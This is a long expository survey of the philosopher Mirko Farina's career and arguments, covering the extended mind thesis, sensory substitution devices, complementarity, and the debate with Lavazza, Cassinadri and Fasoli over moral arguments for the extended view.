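# Mirko Farina: from the extended mind to the ethics of artificial intelligence

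## Training, university posts and co-authors

Mirko Farina is a philosopher of mind and cognitive science who studies how people relate to their tools. His first publications, from around 2010, are about whether a device can be part of someone's mind. His later ones, many written with the Italian neuroethicist Andrea Lavazza, are about the ethics of technology and of AI systems such as ChatGPT. In between, his career took him to Edinburgh, Sydney, London, Kazakhstan and Russia, and he spent several years researching how programmers work.

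### The notebook and the skull

Farina's early work starts from the question of where the mind stops and the rest of the world begins, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers asked in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They thought that the usual boundary, the skin and skull, had no special status. Their first example was the computer game Tetris, in which a player turns falling shapes to fit the gaps below. The researchers David Kirsh and Paul Maglio found that turning a shape through 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination and about 300 on the screen, most of which goes on selecting the button. They also found that players often press the button just to see whether a shape will fit.

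Clark and Chalmers also imagined a brain implant that could rotate the shape as fast as the computer does. They expected readers to count the implant's work as thinking, just like ordinary mental rotation. The button does the same job as the implant and differs only in being outside the head, and whether that difference matters was the point in dispute. From such cases they drew the rule that a part of the world is part of a cognitive process if it works as a process that people would call cognitive without hesitation if it happened in the head. Philosophers call this the parity argument.

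A critic could accept this about rotating shapes and still hold that beliefs are in the brain, so Clark and Chalmers added a second case, which became the famous one. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears of the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They then imagine a twin of Otto, identical from the skin inwards, who once wrote "51st Street" by mistake and so walks to 51st Street. Since the two men differ only in their notebooks, Clark and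 Chalmers conclude that the belief is not simply in the head.

That conclusion, the extended mind thesis, is that things outside the body, such as a notebook or a device, can be literal parts of a person's mind.

Clark and Chalmers reject the obvious objection that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and learns the address itself when he looks. They answer that this adds an extra step to the explanation of nearly everything Otto does, whereas nobody explains what Inga does by saying that she has a belief about the contents of her memory. They also consider the worry that a notebook, unlike a brain, can go missing. They point out that brains fail too, when people are asleep or drunk, and they require only that the resource generally be there when its owner needs it. This condition still excludes a good deal, such as a library that Otto visited once a year.

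The rival position, the embedded view, accepts most of the story about Otto. Its supporters, such as the philosopher Robert Rupert, agree that thinking depends heavily on outside tools but hold that it takes place inside the organism. In *Slaying the Chimera* (2011), a thesis for the University of Edinburgh, Farina explained the difference in terms of causes and parts. On the embedded view the environment acts on the mind as a cause, while on the extended view the outside item is part of the mental process. Critics of the extended view say that its defenders wrongly infer that something is part of a process because it affects that process, when sunlight, for example, makes a plant grow without being part of the plant.

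Watching Otto will not settle this, because both sides expect him to reach the museum with the notebook and to get lost without it. They disagree about whether it explains more to describe a single system made up of a man and a notebook, or a man who keeps consulting a useful object. In a note to their paper, the two inventors of the case explain that they listed their names in order of how strongly they believed the thesis, and Clark's name comes first. Twelve years later, Clark was one of Farina's supervisors.

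### Edinburgh, Sydney and London

Farina holds degrees from Milan, Edinburgh and Macquarie, according to the author's note in Farina (2021), *Embodied cognition*. A profile at The Conversation from Farina's doctoral years also lists a research master's degree in logic and philosophy of science from Amsterdam.

The Edinburgh degree was an MPhil, a research degree below the doctorate, and Farina began it in 2010. Julian Kiverstein, a philosopher of cognitive science, supervised it with Clark and Tillmann Vierkant. In an interview with Macquarie University (2014), Farina said the proudest moment in research so far was signing a first contract with Oxford University Press that same year. Clark and Kiverstein had invited their new student to contribute to an Oxford handbook whose other contributors were all professors. The three wrote a chapter on devices that replace a lost sense, published in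 2015.

In the MPhil thesis, completed in September 2011, Farina defends the extended mind by arguing that brains and tools differ and make up for each other's limits. The two examiners were Mark Sprevak, who had published an objection to the extended mind thesis in 2009, and Michael Wheeler, who was working on a defence of it.

In January 2012 Farina moved to the Department of Cognitive Science at Macquarie University in Sydney for a doctorate under John Sutton. His choice of supervisor followed from the thesis he had just finished, because Sutton was a leading advocate of the complementarity argument, which holds that minds extend because outside resources differ from the brain and add what it lacks. His doctoral thesis is titled *Plasticity, learning and cognition*. The CCD, an Australian research centre for cognition and its disorders, lists 2016 as his graduation year. Macquarie put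 the thesis online only in March 2022, so it may also be cited as Farina (2022).

Farina wrote his thesis by publication, as a set of papers with an introduction and a conclusion. Three chapters are about sensory substitution devices, which pass information from a lost sense through another, for example by turning camera images into sound or touch. The other two are about how culture and repeated practice change the brain and the skills that depend on it. The first chapter is the handbook paper with Kiverstein and Clark, and the third is a paper with Malika Auvray, a specialist in sensory substitution. Farina also worked at Macquarie with Nicolas Bullot on a theory of how people learn from their culture.

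Farina next studied cultural learning, on a British Academy fellowship at King's College London from 2016 to 2019. The project summary in the British Academy's *Postdoctoral Fellowship Awards 2016* describes a disagreement about why humans are so good at imitation and teaching. Some credit inborn mental equipment produced by biological evolution, while others say that children acquire the ability as they grow, through general capacities such as high intelligence. Farina proposed that humans do have special adaptations for learning from one another, but that these adaptations evolved through cultural inheritance.

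Farina's 2011 Edinburgh thesis had relied heavily on neural plasticity, the brain's capacity to reorganise itself in response to injury, training or surroundings. In *Neural plasticity* (2017), a short article from his fellowship years, he warned general readers against making too much of it. He accepted the well-known finding that London taxi drivers have an enlarged rear hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory and navigation, and that the enlargement grows with years on the job. But he dismissed self-help books and brain-training programmes that promise to rewire their customers' brains. He also argued that plasticity alone is unlikely to explain how human thinking develops or evolved. In his view, anyone who invokes it, including philosophers, should say which mechanism is at work and at what level, which is a stricter standard than he had set himself in the thesis.

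Farina spent part of 2017 as a visiting scholar at HSE, a university in Moscow, and by May 2020 he was an assistant professor at Nazarbayev University in Kazakhstan. At the same time, he held a research fellowship at Saint Petersburg State University and an honorary fellowship at King's. *Embodied cognition*, the paper mentioned above, lists all three affiliations. It was written with support from the Russian Science Foundation and appeared online that month, then in a journal issue in 2021.

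In the paper, Farina responds to the psychologist Stephen Goldinger and colleagues, who had argued in 2016 that embodied cognition, the research programme that explains thinking partly through the body and its surroundings, offers no insight into most classic findings of cognitive science. Farina replies that they divided the field into a mild and a radical version and so missed the most promising position, Clark's. Clark holds that the body and its tools play a real part in thinking, but keeps the idea that the brain computes and forms representations. Farina supports this reply with work on vision, robotics and the psychology of sport, on which Farina had already published with Alberto Cei. Farina concedes at the end that defenders of embodied cognition still need to explain more clearly why traditional cognitive science could not absorb its findings. Defenders of the embedded view make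 much the same objection to the extended mind, so by Farina's own account the central dispute was still open after ten years of work.

### Innopolis and after

Farina's next post was at Innopolis University, a technology university near Kazan in Russia. Farina was affiliated with Nazarbayev in May 2020 and moved to Innopolis between then and 2022, probably in 2021. A profile by the Global Solutions Initiative, a network that prepares policy proposals for the G20 governments, lists Farina's post at Innopolis and a policy brief on disease prevention for the Italian G20 presidency of 2021.

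Farina's publications in computing begin in the same year. The bibliography *Mirko Farina*, which covers computer science, has at least 22 entries from 2021 to 2025. It also includes the paper on embodied cognition under the same ORCID, a permanent identifier for researchers, so the philosopher and the software researcher are certainly one person. "Non Verbal Communication in Software Engineering", an empirical study published in *IEEE Access* in 2021, is among the first entries. It examines how colleagues communicate without words in programming, which is usually thought of as work with text, and this subject is closer to his earlier philosophy than most of what followed.

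Much of the rest is practical. Farina and various co-authors reviewed methods for deciding which programming task to do first, and tried to extract corrective actions automatically from code repositories, where teams store their programs and the history of changes to them. A more playful group of papers compares software development with other crafts. One from 2022 looks at filmmaking, and two from 2023 look at storytelling. An empirical study, also from 2023, compares music production with agile development, in which programmers build software in short cycles and revise it as they go. A 2024 review covers sparsity in transformers, which means leaving out some of their connections or calculations. Transformers are the type of neural network behind large language models, the AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply to prompts.

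From 2022 Farina headed Innopolis University's Human-Machine Interaction Lab, according to IAI, the British Institute of Art and Ideas. The lab brought philosophers and social scientists together with computer scientists and people from industry. The university describes the lab's philosophical starting point as distributed cognition, a close relative of the extended mind thesis that treats thinking as a property of systems larger than one person, such as a team with its instruments. It also says the lab will recommend ways to regulate AI, in fields from the organisation of labour to digital surveillance, and promote AI for "social good and moral enhancement". These are stated aims, and the lab's papers may not rely on a link between the theory of mind and the ethics of AI, but the description does establish that Farina's group saw the two as a single programme by the early 2020s.

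By 2024, Farina had moved to the Institute for Digital Economy and Artificial Systems, which Xiamen University and Lomonosov Moscow State University set up together. There he again headed a laboratory for human-machine interaction.

Sources differ on Farina's academic rank. Profiles from IAI (2022 or later) and the Global Solutions Initiative (2021 or later) call Farina an assistant professor at Innopolis, though the second also uses "A/Prof", which in Australia means associate professor. By 2024 Farina had the title of associate professor for the Innopolis years and full professor of philosophy and computer science at the new institute. A promotion at Innopolis would explain the change from assistant to associate professor. The title of full professor is harder to reconcile with an undated Chinese-language profile from Xi'an Jiaotong University (XJTU), which mentions books from 2024 but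 describes Farina as a senior researcher at the same institute. The XJTU profile also credits Farina with about 100 peer-reviewed publications, compared with 41 in the Global Solutions Initiative's profile, and with founding the *Journal of Digital Innovation*.

Farina wrote many of the later philosophical publications with Lavazza, whose background is in moral philosophy. Lavazza works in neuroethics, which deals with the moral questions raised by brain science and its technologies. Around 2024 Lavazza was a senior research fellow at the Centro Universitario Internazionale in Arezzo and taught neuroethics as an adjunct professor at the universities of Milan and Pavia. By then Lavazza had published more than 110 papers and a dozen books in Italian and English. Farina and Lavazza have written together on the moral consequences of the extended mind and on ChatGPT, and they edited a volume on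 expertise with Duncan Pritchard, a philosopher of knowledge at the University of California, Irvine.

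## Early research: tools, brains and sensory substitution

The vOICe, which Peter Meijer introduced in 1992, turns pictures into sound. Farina's *Neither Touch nor Vision* (2013) describes a version in which a blind person wears sunglasses fitted with a camera, a smartphone converts each greyscale image into sound column by column, and earbuds play the result. The sound depends on the position and brightness of the pixels. Beginners understand little of what they hear, but practised users can locate unfamiliar objects, judge their size and shape, and find their way around. In his early work, Farina asks whether such a device becomes part of its user's mind, and whether the user is hearing, seeing or doing something new.

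### From parity to complementarity

According to the parity argument, the vOICe is part of the user's mind if it does the same job as a cognitive process in the head, so the conclusion depends on how closely the two jobs must match. In the Edinburgh thesis, Farina discusses how Otto's notebook differs from Inga's memory. Rupert and two other philosophers, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, pointed out that human memory has quirks that no notebook shares. For example, people remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, and old associations interfere with learning new ones. Daniel Weiskopf added that a person's beliefs normally adjust to one another. If Inga learns that the museum has moved, she will also change her plans for lunch nearby, but Otto's notebook will keep every out-of-date entry until he crosses it out.

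Sensory substitution devices also fall short of eyesight. In a standard eye test, blind people using a device that sends camera images to the tongue had an acuity of about 40/860, compared with 20/20 for normal vision.

Clark answered that such details do not matter as long as the information is available to guide reasoning and behaviour. Anyone who insisted on them, he argued, would have to deny that a Martian with a differently built memory could remember anything. Clark and Chalmers had limited what counts as part of the mind by requiring that an outside resource be portable, easy to reach and automatically trusted. But Mark Sprevak, one of Farina's examiners, had shown that the same kind of argument undermines these conditions. He imagined a Martian insomniac that can retrieve memories only after a good night's sleep, which it hardly ever gets. It still has memories, so easy access cannot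 be a requirement, and Sprevak rejected the other conditions in the same way. Without them, almost anything a person might consult could count as part of the mind. Farina concluded that the debate was stuck, because nobody had found a generally accepted standard of similarity that was neither too loose nor too strict.

The complementarity argument avoids the problem because it does not require similarity. Farina accepts the differences that critics point out, but argues that they are what make tools useful. Otto's notebook helps him because it retains information he would forget. The vOICe's camera detects light for a user whose eyes cannot, and the user's brain then works out from the sounds where the door is, which the phone cannot do.

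This answers the objection from differences, but it also removes the original reason for calling the outside process cognitive, which was its similarity to an inner one. Mark Rowlands and Michael Wheeler, who both defend the extended mind, noticed this problem. Without that reason, critics can repeat that causing a thought is not the same as being part of it. Sutton responded by setting the metaphysics aside. He thought that once scientists had described in detail how much people's thinking depends on their surroundings, little would be left of the embedded view as a separate position. Farina found this attractive, but he admitted in a footnote that he wanted to defeat his opponents on their own metaphysical terms, and he left open whether he had succeeded.

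### How practice changes the brain

His attempt rests on the premise that what people do repeatedly, including with cultural tools, shapes how their brains develop, so that their brains come to work together with things outside them.

Farina relies here on findings from neuroscience. In 1963 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported on kittens that had grown up with one eye stitched shut until the age of three months. About 85 per cent of the brain cells they studied responded to the eye that had stayed open, and very few to the other. Sadato and colleagues found in 1996 that the visual cortex of blind people is active when they read Braille. Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Roy Hamilton then blindfolded sighted adults for five days while they learned Braille, and by the end their visual cortex was responding to touch and sound. Farina also cites research showing that young babies can distinguish the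 sounds of all the world's languages, but that this ability narrows at around eleven months as they learn their own.

These findings are good evidence that experience shapes the brain, but only some of them concern tools. The kittens' brains changed because of deprivation, not tool use. The changes are also all inside the head, as a supporter of the embedded view would expect.

So Farina still has to show that when a brain adapts to a tool, the tool becomes part of the mind. Adams and Aizawa had already argued against this step. In an air conditioner, they said, the evaporation coil cools the air, but the fan and the condenser don't, even though they are part of the same system. Likewise, a person and a device could form one system without the device doing any thinking. Farina replies that the coil can't cool the air without the other parts, and that the parts of an air conditioner have fixed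 functions, whereas a brain keeps learning new ones as it incorporates outside resources.

Aizawa replied in private correspondence that a regular drinker's stomach does adapt to alcohol, but nobody thinks the bottle of grappa in the cabinet is part of the drinker's digestive system. Farina looks for the difference in what happens to the output. When a person works with a tool, the result returns to the brain as a new input and prompts more thinking, whereas digestion has no such feedback loop with the bottle. The vOICe fits this description well, because the sound changes when its user turns her head, and she uses that change to decide where to turn next.

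This distinguishes the vOICe from the grappa, but it does not show that the device is part of the user's mind. Feedback is a kind of causal connection, and the critics had already agreed that there was one. A heater warms a room, and the room's temperature switches the heater off, but the air is not part of the heater. Farina says that he may not have a knock-down argument, and claims only that the facts about development make it harder to think of the brain as the mind's container.

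### Hearing, touch or something else

Farina's account of how the device affects its user's experience is more original. He needed one to answer a possible objection to his use of the example. If a vOICe user just hears sounds and has learned to draw conclusions from them, the device has given her information but no new ability to perceive.

The philosophers Ned Block and Jesse Prinz argue that the experience stays in the sense that the device uses, just as someone who taps an object with a stick can feel its size and shape without seeing it. Susan Hurley and Alva Noë argue that a trained user's experience becomes visual, because the user has to master the same links between movement and sensation as a sighted person. For example, an object's image grows as the user approaches it and disappears when something opaque gets in the way. Paul Bach-y-Rita, who pioneered these devices in the 1960s,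 told a story that supports their view. He once zoomed the camera without warning while a participant was receiving the image through vibrating pins on the back, and the participant moved sharply backwards, as if something were coming from in front.

Farina thinks that both sides have overlooked a third possibility. Block and Prinz give good reasons to deny that the experience is visual, but then assume that it must be touch or hearing. They also generalise from users of the tongue device, few of whom had trained for more than six to eight hours. Against Hurley and Noë, he points out in the thesis that device users have poor acuity and lack visual sensations such as colour. He prefers the results of an experiment by Malika Auvray and colleagues, who trained blindfolded sighted people on the vOICe for fifteen hours. One participant said that locating an object felt like seeing, and that recognising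 its shape felt like hearing.

Farina himself proposes that long-term users acquire an artificial form of synaesthesia, a condition in which one sensation automatically brings on another, so that some people see colours when they hear words. He takes the label from Jamie Ward and Peter Meijer, the vOICe's inventor, who published the testimony of long-term users in 2010. One user reported that certain sounds, such as Bach playing in the next room, made shapes appear in the mind's eye. A passing police car produced a light grey arc. This happened without the device, which Farina considers very important because ordinary synaesthesia is also stable over time. He adds that some neuroscientists attribute both conditions to existing but normally suppressed connections between brain areas.

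The case is suggestive, and in the thesis he calls it an "empirically informed speculation". It depends heavily on what a few people said about their own experience. Prinz had also suggested that users who could once see may be drawing on visual memories, which would explain a grey arc without any new kind of perception. Also, the vOICe is designed to inform its users about their surroundings, whereas the colours a synaesthete sees on hearing a word carry no such information. Farina does not resolve this difference.

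Other researchers have rejected the choice between the two senses without appealing to synaesthesia. Auvray and Myin (2009), in *Perception with compensatory devices*, had already described the experience as a transformation or extension of perception, and compared the devices with other tools that enhance the mind. *Sensory Substitution is Substitution* offers a "metamodal spatial view", according to which the experience belongs to neither the lost sense nor the one that replaces it. So even if Farina is right that there is a third possibility, it may not involve synaesthesia.

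He returned to the question in *Patrolling the Boundaries of Synaesthesia* (Auvray and Farina, 2017), which critically assesses temporary and artificially induced forms of synaesthetic experience, the category his proposal belongs to. Farina cites this chapter in the 2021 survey of embodied cognition to support the general point that people use technology to enhance their skills, but he does not mention the synaesthesia proposal there. In the encyclopedia entry *Sensory Substitution*, Auvray (2025) describes users' experience as having "specific multisensory characteristics", a claim that is compatible with the proposal but much weaker.

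### Consciousness and the detached tool

If a device can change what its user experiences, the experience might depend directly on the device. In *Do Sensory Substitution Devices Extend the Conscious Mind?* (2012), Kiverstein and Farina consider whether the physical basis of consciousness can extend beyond the brain.

They start from an argument by Hurley and Noë about what happens when a brain area receives unusual input. After an amputation, some people feel a touch on the face as a touch on the missing arm, because the area that used to serve the arm now receives signals from the face. The experience follows the area's old function. When blind people read Braille, by contrast, their visual cortex is active but they feel touch, so the experience follows the new input. Hurley and Noë say that brain activity alone cannot explain why the experience changes in one case and not in the other.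 They explain the difference by how the brain area takes part in a person's interactions with the world, and conclude that consciousness depends on brain, body and world together.

Clark, although himself a proponent of the extended mind, disagreed. He argued that Hurley and Noë had explained what an experience is about, not what physically produces it, and that a theory confined to the brain could also appeal to how brain areas work together. Kiverstein and Farina accept these criticisms. But they think that because Clark counts sensory substitution as a case in which the mind extends, he should also accept that the conscious mind extends in such cases.

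By the time this chapter came out, Farina had already backed away from its argument. In his thesis, finished the year before, he made the same challenge to Clark but also reported an objection that Chalmers had raised in private correspondence. The objection persuaded him that brain plasticity and close integration with a device probably cannot establish extended consciousness. Wheeler, his other examiner, discussed the argument again in *Not What it's Like but Where it's Like* (2015), and in his writing on extended consciousness that year he did not find the case from sensory substitution decisive. The publisher, John Benjamins, lists 27 later works that cite the chapter. In the title of one, Marco Facchin and Niccolò Negro place the machinery of consciousness "(probably) still in the head".

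That left the more modest claim that the device extends cognition. To defend it, Farina had to answer Rupert, who describes tool use as a causal interaction between a person and a separate object. Farina replies that this does not fit sensory substitution because, with training, the device becomes part of the user's body schema, the brain's working model of the body and its reach, and user and device form a single system. Reports from users support part of this. One man wrote that he gradually stopped noticing the pins vibrating on his back, and researchers found that they could move the pins to a user's abdomen without loss of performance.

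Rupert has the stronger argument on the main point, although "detached" is certainly a poor word for a device that its user has stopped noticing. The body schema is in the brain, so a change in it is another inner effect of using a tool. Users keep their skill when the pins move, which suggests that the skill lies in what the brain has learned. Farina's evidence for synaesthesia supports the same conclusion, because some people see shapes even when they are not wearing the vOICe. They still need the device for tasks such as finding a door, but the embedded view also predicts this.

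### The 2021 survey

Farina's 2021 survey addressed a broader criticism of embodied cognition. Goldinger and colleagues had reviewed nine classic topics in cognitive psychology, including face perception and word frequency effects, and judged embodied cognition "theoretically vacuous" for nearly all of cognition.

Farina answers by citing Dana Ballard's studies of eye movements, which indicate that people look at a scene again whenever they need a particular piece of information, rather than keeping a detailed picture of it in their heads. He also cites Sian Beilock and colleagues, who compared athletes with fans who had little experience of playing. When both groups watched the sport, the athletes' brains were more active in areas that plan and control movement. Lindsay Oberman and colleagues found that people biting on a pen became worse at recognising emotions that are expressed with the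 same muscles. Farina also discusses robots such as Atlas, a humanoid that can cross rocky ground and stay upright on one foot when pushed. He counts its balance and planning as cognitive, and notes that many robots of this kind still rely on some internal map of their surroundings. This reliance fits Clark's position better than the radical one, which is an attempt to explain cognition without internal representations.

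These findings are specific, so the research programme that produced them is not vacuous. But Goldinger and colleagues could reply that hardly any of the findings concern the topics on their list. Farina anticipates this reply and objects that Goldinger and colleagues treat cognition as whatever cognitive psychologists traditionally study. He also admits that embodied cognition has been less successful in some of the areas they chose, which concedes much of their complaint.

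The findings also do not settle the older dispute with the embedded view. Biting on a pen affects how well someone reads a face, but that does not make the facial muscles part of the recognition. In summarising complementarity in the survey, Farina writes that tools and cultural practices can "cause" changes in the organisation of the brain, and Rupert could accept this. For the stronger claim that the tools are part of the mind, Farina refers to a 2011 paper with Kiverstein, which used the same argument from development as his thesis.

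## The moral case for the extended mind

Supporters of the embedded view could accept nearly all the evidence that Farina had gathered about brains and tools. In 2022, he and Lavazza called the dispute a stalemate in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* and proposed choosing between the two views by their moral consequences instead. They preferred the extended view, which they thought more progressive and inclusive.

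### The argument from stalemate

Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Metaphysical argument cannot settle whether a closely integrated tool is part of its user's mind or only a strong influence on it.
2. In that situation people may let their moral preferences guide the choice, and may treat the view they prefer as a description of the facts.
3. The extended view has better moral consequences, because it is more progressive and more inclusive.
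4. People should therefore adopt the extended view.

Even critics such as Cassinadri and Fasoli (2023) take the stalemate as their starting point. In *Rejecting the extended cognition moral narrative*, they rely on work by Sprevak and Matthew Barker to support it. As in Otto's case, both views predict the same behaviour, and no experiment can currently decide between them.

Karina Vold had been more hopeful, arguing in *Overcoming Deadlock* that there were both scientific and ethical reasons to prefer the extended view, including its simplicity and explanatory power. Cassinadri and Fasoli doubt that simplicity favours either side. The embedded view needs an extra category for processes that are part thinking and part something else, while the extended view avoids that category but has to count more of the world as mental. They allow that the stalemate could end if philosophers agreed on what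 makes any process cognitive. Whether a notebook qualifies would then be an empirical question that could be answered without a moral argument.

The third step depends on what the two terms of praise mean. Farina and Lavazza connect inclusiveness with "a plurality of ends and ways of flourishing" and with people's freedom to choose among them. Progressiveness means accepting positive change in new directions, but the extended view doesn't specify which changes are positive. Someone could believe that planning software had become part of students' minds and still think they should stop handing their planning over to it. A supporter of the embedded view can also welcome as many ways of living as anyone else.

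In a companion paper, *Mind embedded or extended* (2022), Farina and Lavazza looked for support for the extended mind thesis in transhumanism and posthumanism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, and posthumanists question whether a fixed human nature sets people apart from machines and other animals. Farina and Lavazza began with the idea of *homo faber*, the human as a maker of tools, and with the plasticity of the body schema, which Farina had already used in his work on sensory substitution. They concluded that the extended view is anthropologically preferable and more desirable morally and socially. They also hoped to win transhumanists and posthumanists over to the thesis, as a possible "gamechanger" in their debates.

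People who already want to merge with their technology may well find the extended view attractive. The argument's two starting ideas, that humans have always made tools and that the body schema adjusts to them, don't settle the choice for anyone else, since Rupert can accept both. To settle it, the argument also needs the transhumanist's values, which many people reject.

### Tools that people notice

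Farina and Lavazza blamed the stalemate partly on too much metaphysics and partly on confusion about transparency, which occurs when a practised user acts through a tool without attending to it. A carpenter hammering well, for example, thinks about the nail rather than the hammer. Clark and Wheeler had treated transparency as a requirement. They reasoned that a tool its user still notices is an object the user deals with, so it cannot be part of the user's mind.

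Farina and Lavazza were among several philosophers who came to reject this requirement. One reason to reject it is that people also notice their own thinking. Someone struggling to recall a name is aware of the effort, yet the memory is still theirs. Farina had earlier emphasized the case of the man who stopped feeling the pins vibrating on his back. He could still cite that case as a sign of close integration without requiring the same of every tool.

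The requirement that a tool go unnoticed in use matters for the moral argument because many aids for disabled people would fail it. A person has to look at a communication board or a written schedule to use it. With this requirement, the extended view would leave out many of the people Farina and Lavazza hoped it would include.

Defenders of transparency have since replied that critics treat it too crudely. They argue that an object can be both transparent and opaque to the same person at the same time, and that transparency, understood this way, is necessary after all. For example, a woman consulting her schedule might notice the paper and the handwriting while thinking about her afternoon. This answers the complaint about aids that people look at, but it also makes the requirement much easier to meet, so it will exclude fewer tools than Clark and Wheeler intended.

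### Cassinadri's four objections

The first published reply came from a former student, Guido Cassinadri, who thanked Farina for introducing him to the debate and criticised four of the arguments that Farina and Lavazza had used. A case from the philosopher Caroline King helps to compare these arguments. Dana, a student with a learning disability, plans and makes decisions using a graphic organiser, a chart that sets out ideas and how they connect. Suppose she keeps it on a tablet, and someone deliberately smashes the tablet.

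The argument from legitimate interventions is about which ways of changing a mind are acceptable. If Dana's organiser is part of her mind, then changing or destroying it is in the same moral category as acting on her brain, and giving her a better one is as legitimate as treating her brain directly. Cassinadri replies that people can judge such acts alike without believing that minds extend. They need only adopt what he calls a "moral veil of metabolic ignorance", which means judging what was done to Dana without first asking whether the thing affected was inside her body. He accepts this as a useful moral rule of thumb but denies that it requires any claim about where her mind is.

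According to the argument from extended agency, the extended view gives Dana full ownership of what she does. Her plans are her own work because the organiser is part of the agent who made them, and whoever smashed it damaged that agent. Here too, Cassinadri thinks we can reach the same moral judgement whether the organiser was part of Dana's thinking or a cause of it. Her ability to run her own life depended on the organiser, and the attacker took that ability away.

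The argument from better protection is that the extended view protects people like Dana more securely. Its premise is that full moral status belongs to beings with sophisticated cognitive capacities, and on the extended view Dana counts as having the capacities that she has together with her device. Cassinadri objects that this is an improvement only if Dana would have less than full moral status without the device. That is a disturbing assumption about disabled people, and it would also leave infants and people with severe cognitive impairments unprotected, a difficulty that philosophers call the problem of marginal cases. Dana would also have the weakest claim to protection on the day after the attack that smashed her tablet, when she needs it most.

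According to the argument from better treatment, society will treat people like Dana better if it sees them as extended and capable. Cassinadri answers that help depends on recognising what a person cannot do unaided. If Dana and her tablet together have no deficit, a school has less reason to pay for the tablet, train her to use it, or give her extra time while she waits for a new one.

This last objection is somewhat hasty, because a school could believe that the tablet is part of Dana's mind and conclude that replacing it is as urgent as treating an injury. But that strengthens Cassinadri's general point that the extended view has no moral content of its own. Each of the four conclusions requires an added moral assumption, which a supporter of the embedded view can usually make too.

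Farina and Lavazza published a short reply in the same journal within the year. They maintained that there were still moral reasons to prefer the extended view and that it remained the more inclusive and progressive of the two. Cassinadri and Fasoli later complained that nobody who used moral arguments for the extended mind had yet justified the move from what is morally preferable to what is true.

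Cases like Dana's also matter to lawyers. In 2016 Adam Carter and Orestis Palermos asked whether compromising someone's computer could be a personal assault rather than damage to property. The extended view seems to give a reason for saying yes, but a May 2026 paper in *Philosophical Psychology* argued that the view gives no advantage in judging personal assault. Dana's case suggests why that could be right. Without deciding where her mind is located, a court can punish the attacker severely because he knew that she depended on the tablet and because losing it left her unable to manage her studies.

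The extended view might even give the wrong answer about timing. *Against Strong Ethical Parity*, an article on brain stimulation, stresses that claims about extended cognition are usually about processes, such as remembering, and not about objects or states, such as memories. On that reading, the tablet is part of Dana's thinking only while she is using it. An attacker who broke it at night would be destroying an ordinary object, though Dana would be just as badly off in the morning. Clark and Chalmers could avoid this result, because they credited Otto with a standing belief even when his notebook was closed, but they would have to defend the claim about standing beliefs as well as the one about processes.

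### Whether tools diminish their users

Farina and Lavazza also used an argument from the philosopher Robert Clowes, who had written in 2013 about phones and online services that remember things for people. The worry about such tools goes back to Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates warns that writing will weaken memory. People who navigate by GPS, for instance, get less of the practice that a sense of direction needs. Clowes thought that the embedded view makes such changes look like pure loss, as if people were giving up mental abilities to their gadgets. On the extended view, the gadgets become part of people's minds. Farina and Lavazza agreed, and added that people who incorporate tools in this way "can become smarter".

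Cassinadri and Fasoli find this far too simple. They introduce two other students with Dana's disability. Ava hands all her planning and decisions to ChatGPT, while Emma refuses any help, works very hard and gets poor results. If Dana's organiser and Ava's chatbot are both parts of their users' minds, Dana and Ava seem equally capable, although Dana has to arrange, update and interpret her chart and Ava only has to ask. A teacher would want to know the difference, and so would an examiner, who needs a basis for saying that a student who passes off a machine's work as her own is cheating.

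On the embedded view, relying on a tool can also be admirable. Pilots and surgeons use checklists because they know that memory fails under pressure, and colleagues who trust their memories do more of the thinking themselves but make more mistakes. Cassinadri and Fasoli call knowing when to rely on a tool a metacognitive skill, meaning that it involves thinking about one's own thinking. Dana has this skill and Emma doesn't. This account is a good reply to Clowes because it doesn't treat people who depend on tools as diminished.

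Cassinadri and Fasoli also accuse Clowes, Farina, Lavazza and others of ableism for treating dependence as something shameful that a theory must explain away. This charge looks too strong against Farina and Lavazza, who contrast becoming smarter with becoming less efficient in the passage quoted as evidence. A person can be inefficient without being worth less. But if, as the criticism implies, there is nothing wrong with needing a tool, then the embedded view, on which Dana needs one, does her no injustice, and the moral case for the extended view becomes much less urgent. Defenders of the extended mind could also meet the point about Ava by stating how closely a tool must be integrated before it counts as part of the mind. Cassinadri and Fasoli acknowledge that many defenders state such conditions, though not those who argue from morality.

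### Moral appeal as a reason to believe

The step from moral preference to fact is the most contested part of the argument. Farina and Lavazza admit that people who take it will not be certain that the world matches their preferences. Cassinadri and Fasoli compare it to the naturalistic fallacy in reverse, because it uses a view about what ought to be to support a description of what is. They think that people need the most accurate account they can get of how Dana uses her organiser before they can decide what she is owed.

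In most subjects they would obviously be right. It would be better if a new drug had no side effects, but that isn't evidence that it has none. Likewise, if there is a fact about whether Dana's mind includes her organiser and philosophers don't know it, the appeal of one answer doesn't make it more likely to be true.

The moral argument for the extended mind is stronger if there is no fact about where the mind is located. King comes close to saying this. She sets the metaphysical question aside, drawing on James Ladyman and Don Ross, who regard talk of where cognition is contained as a leftover from immature science. We then have to choose how to use the word "mind", and practical and moral considerations can properly influence that choice. Philosophers of race and gender already argue this way when they ask which concepts would best help combat racism and sexism. Cassinadri and Fasoli discuss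 this defence and reply that the extended view would serve disabled people badly even as a chosen concept, because it hides the differences between students such as Dana and Ava.

Farina and Lavazza, however, say that the preferable view can count as a description of the facts, which a decision about words would not establish. Letting morality decide is also risky for them, because bad consequences could then count against a theory just as good ones could support it. *Review of Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law* discusses a book by Palermos, who holds that accepting the extended mind means rethinking mental privacy, mental integrity and personal integrity. The reviewer worries that this would treat people's thoughts and their devices too much alike, and suggests that the consequences change how we should see the extended mind thesis itself.

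### Brain implants and neurorights

In a later paper, *The ‘NeuroGate’*, Farina and Lavazza (2024) review research on brain-machine interfaces, which connect the nervous system to a computer, and neuromorphic computing, which builds hardware modelled on the brain. From these they imagine a complete integration of human and computer, which they admit is fictional but expect to arrive soon. Existing implants make a narrower connection. Neuralink's N1, for example, records a paralysed person's brain activity when they intend to move and sends it wirelessly to a computer, which they can then control.

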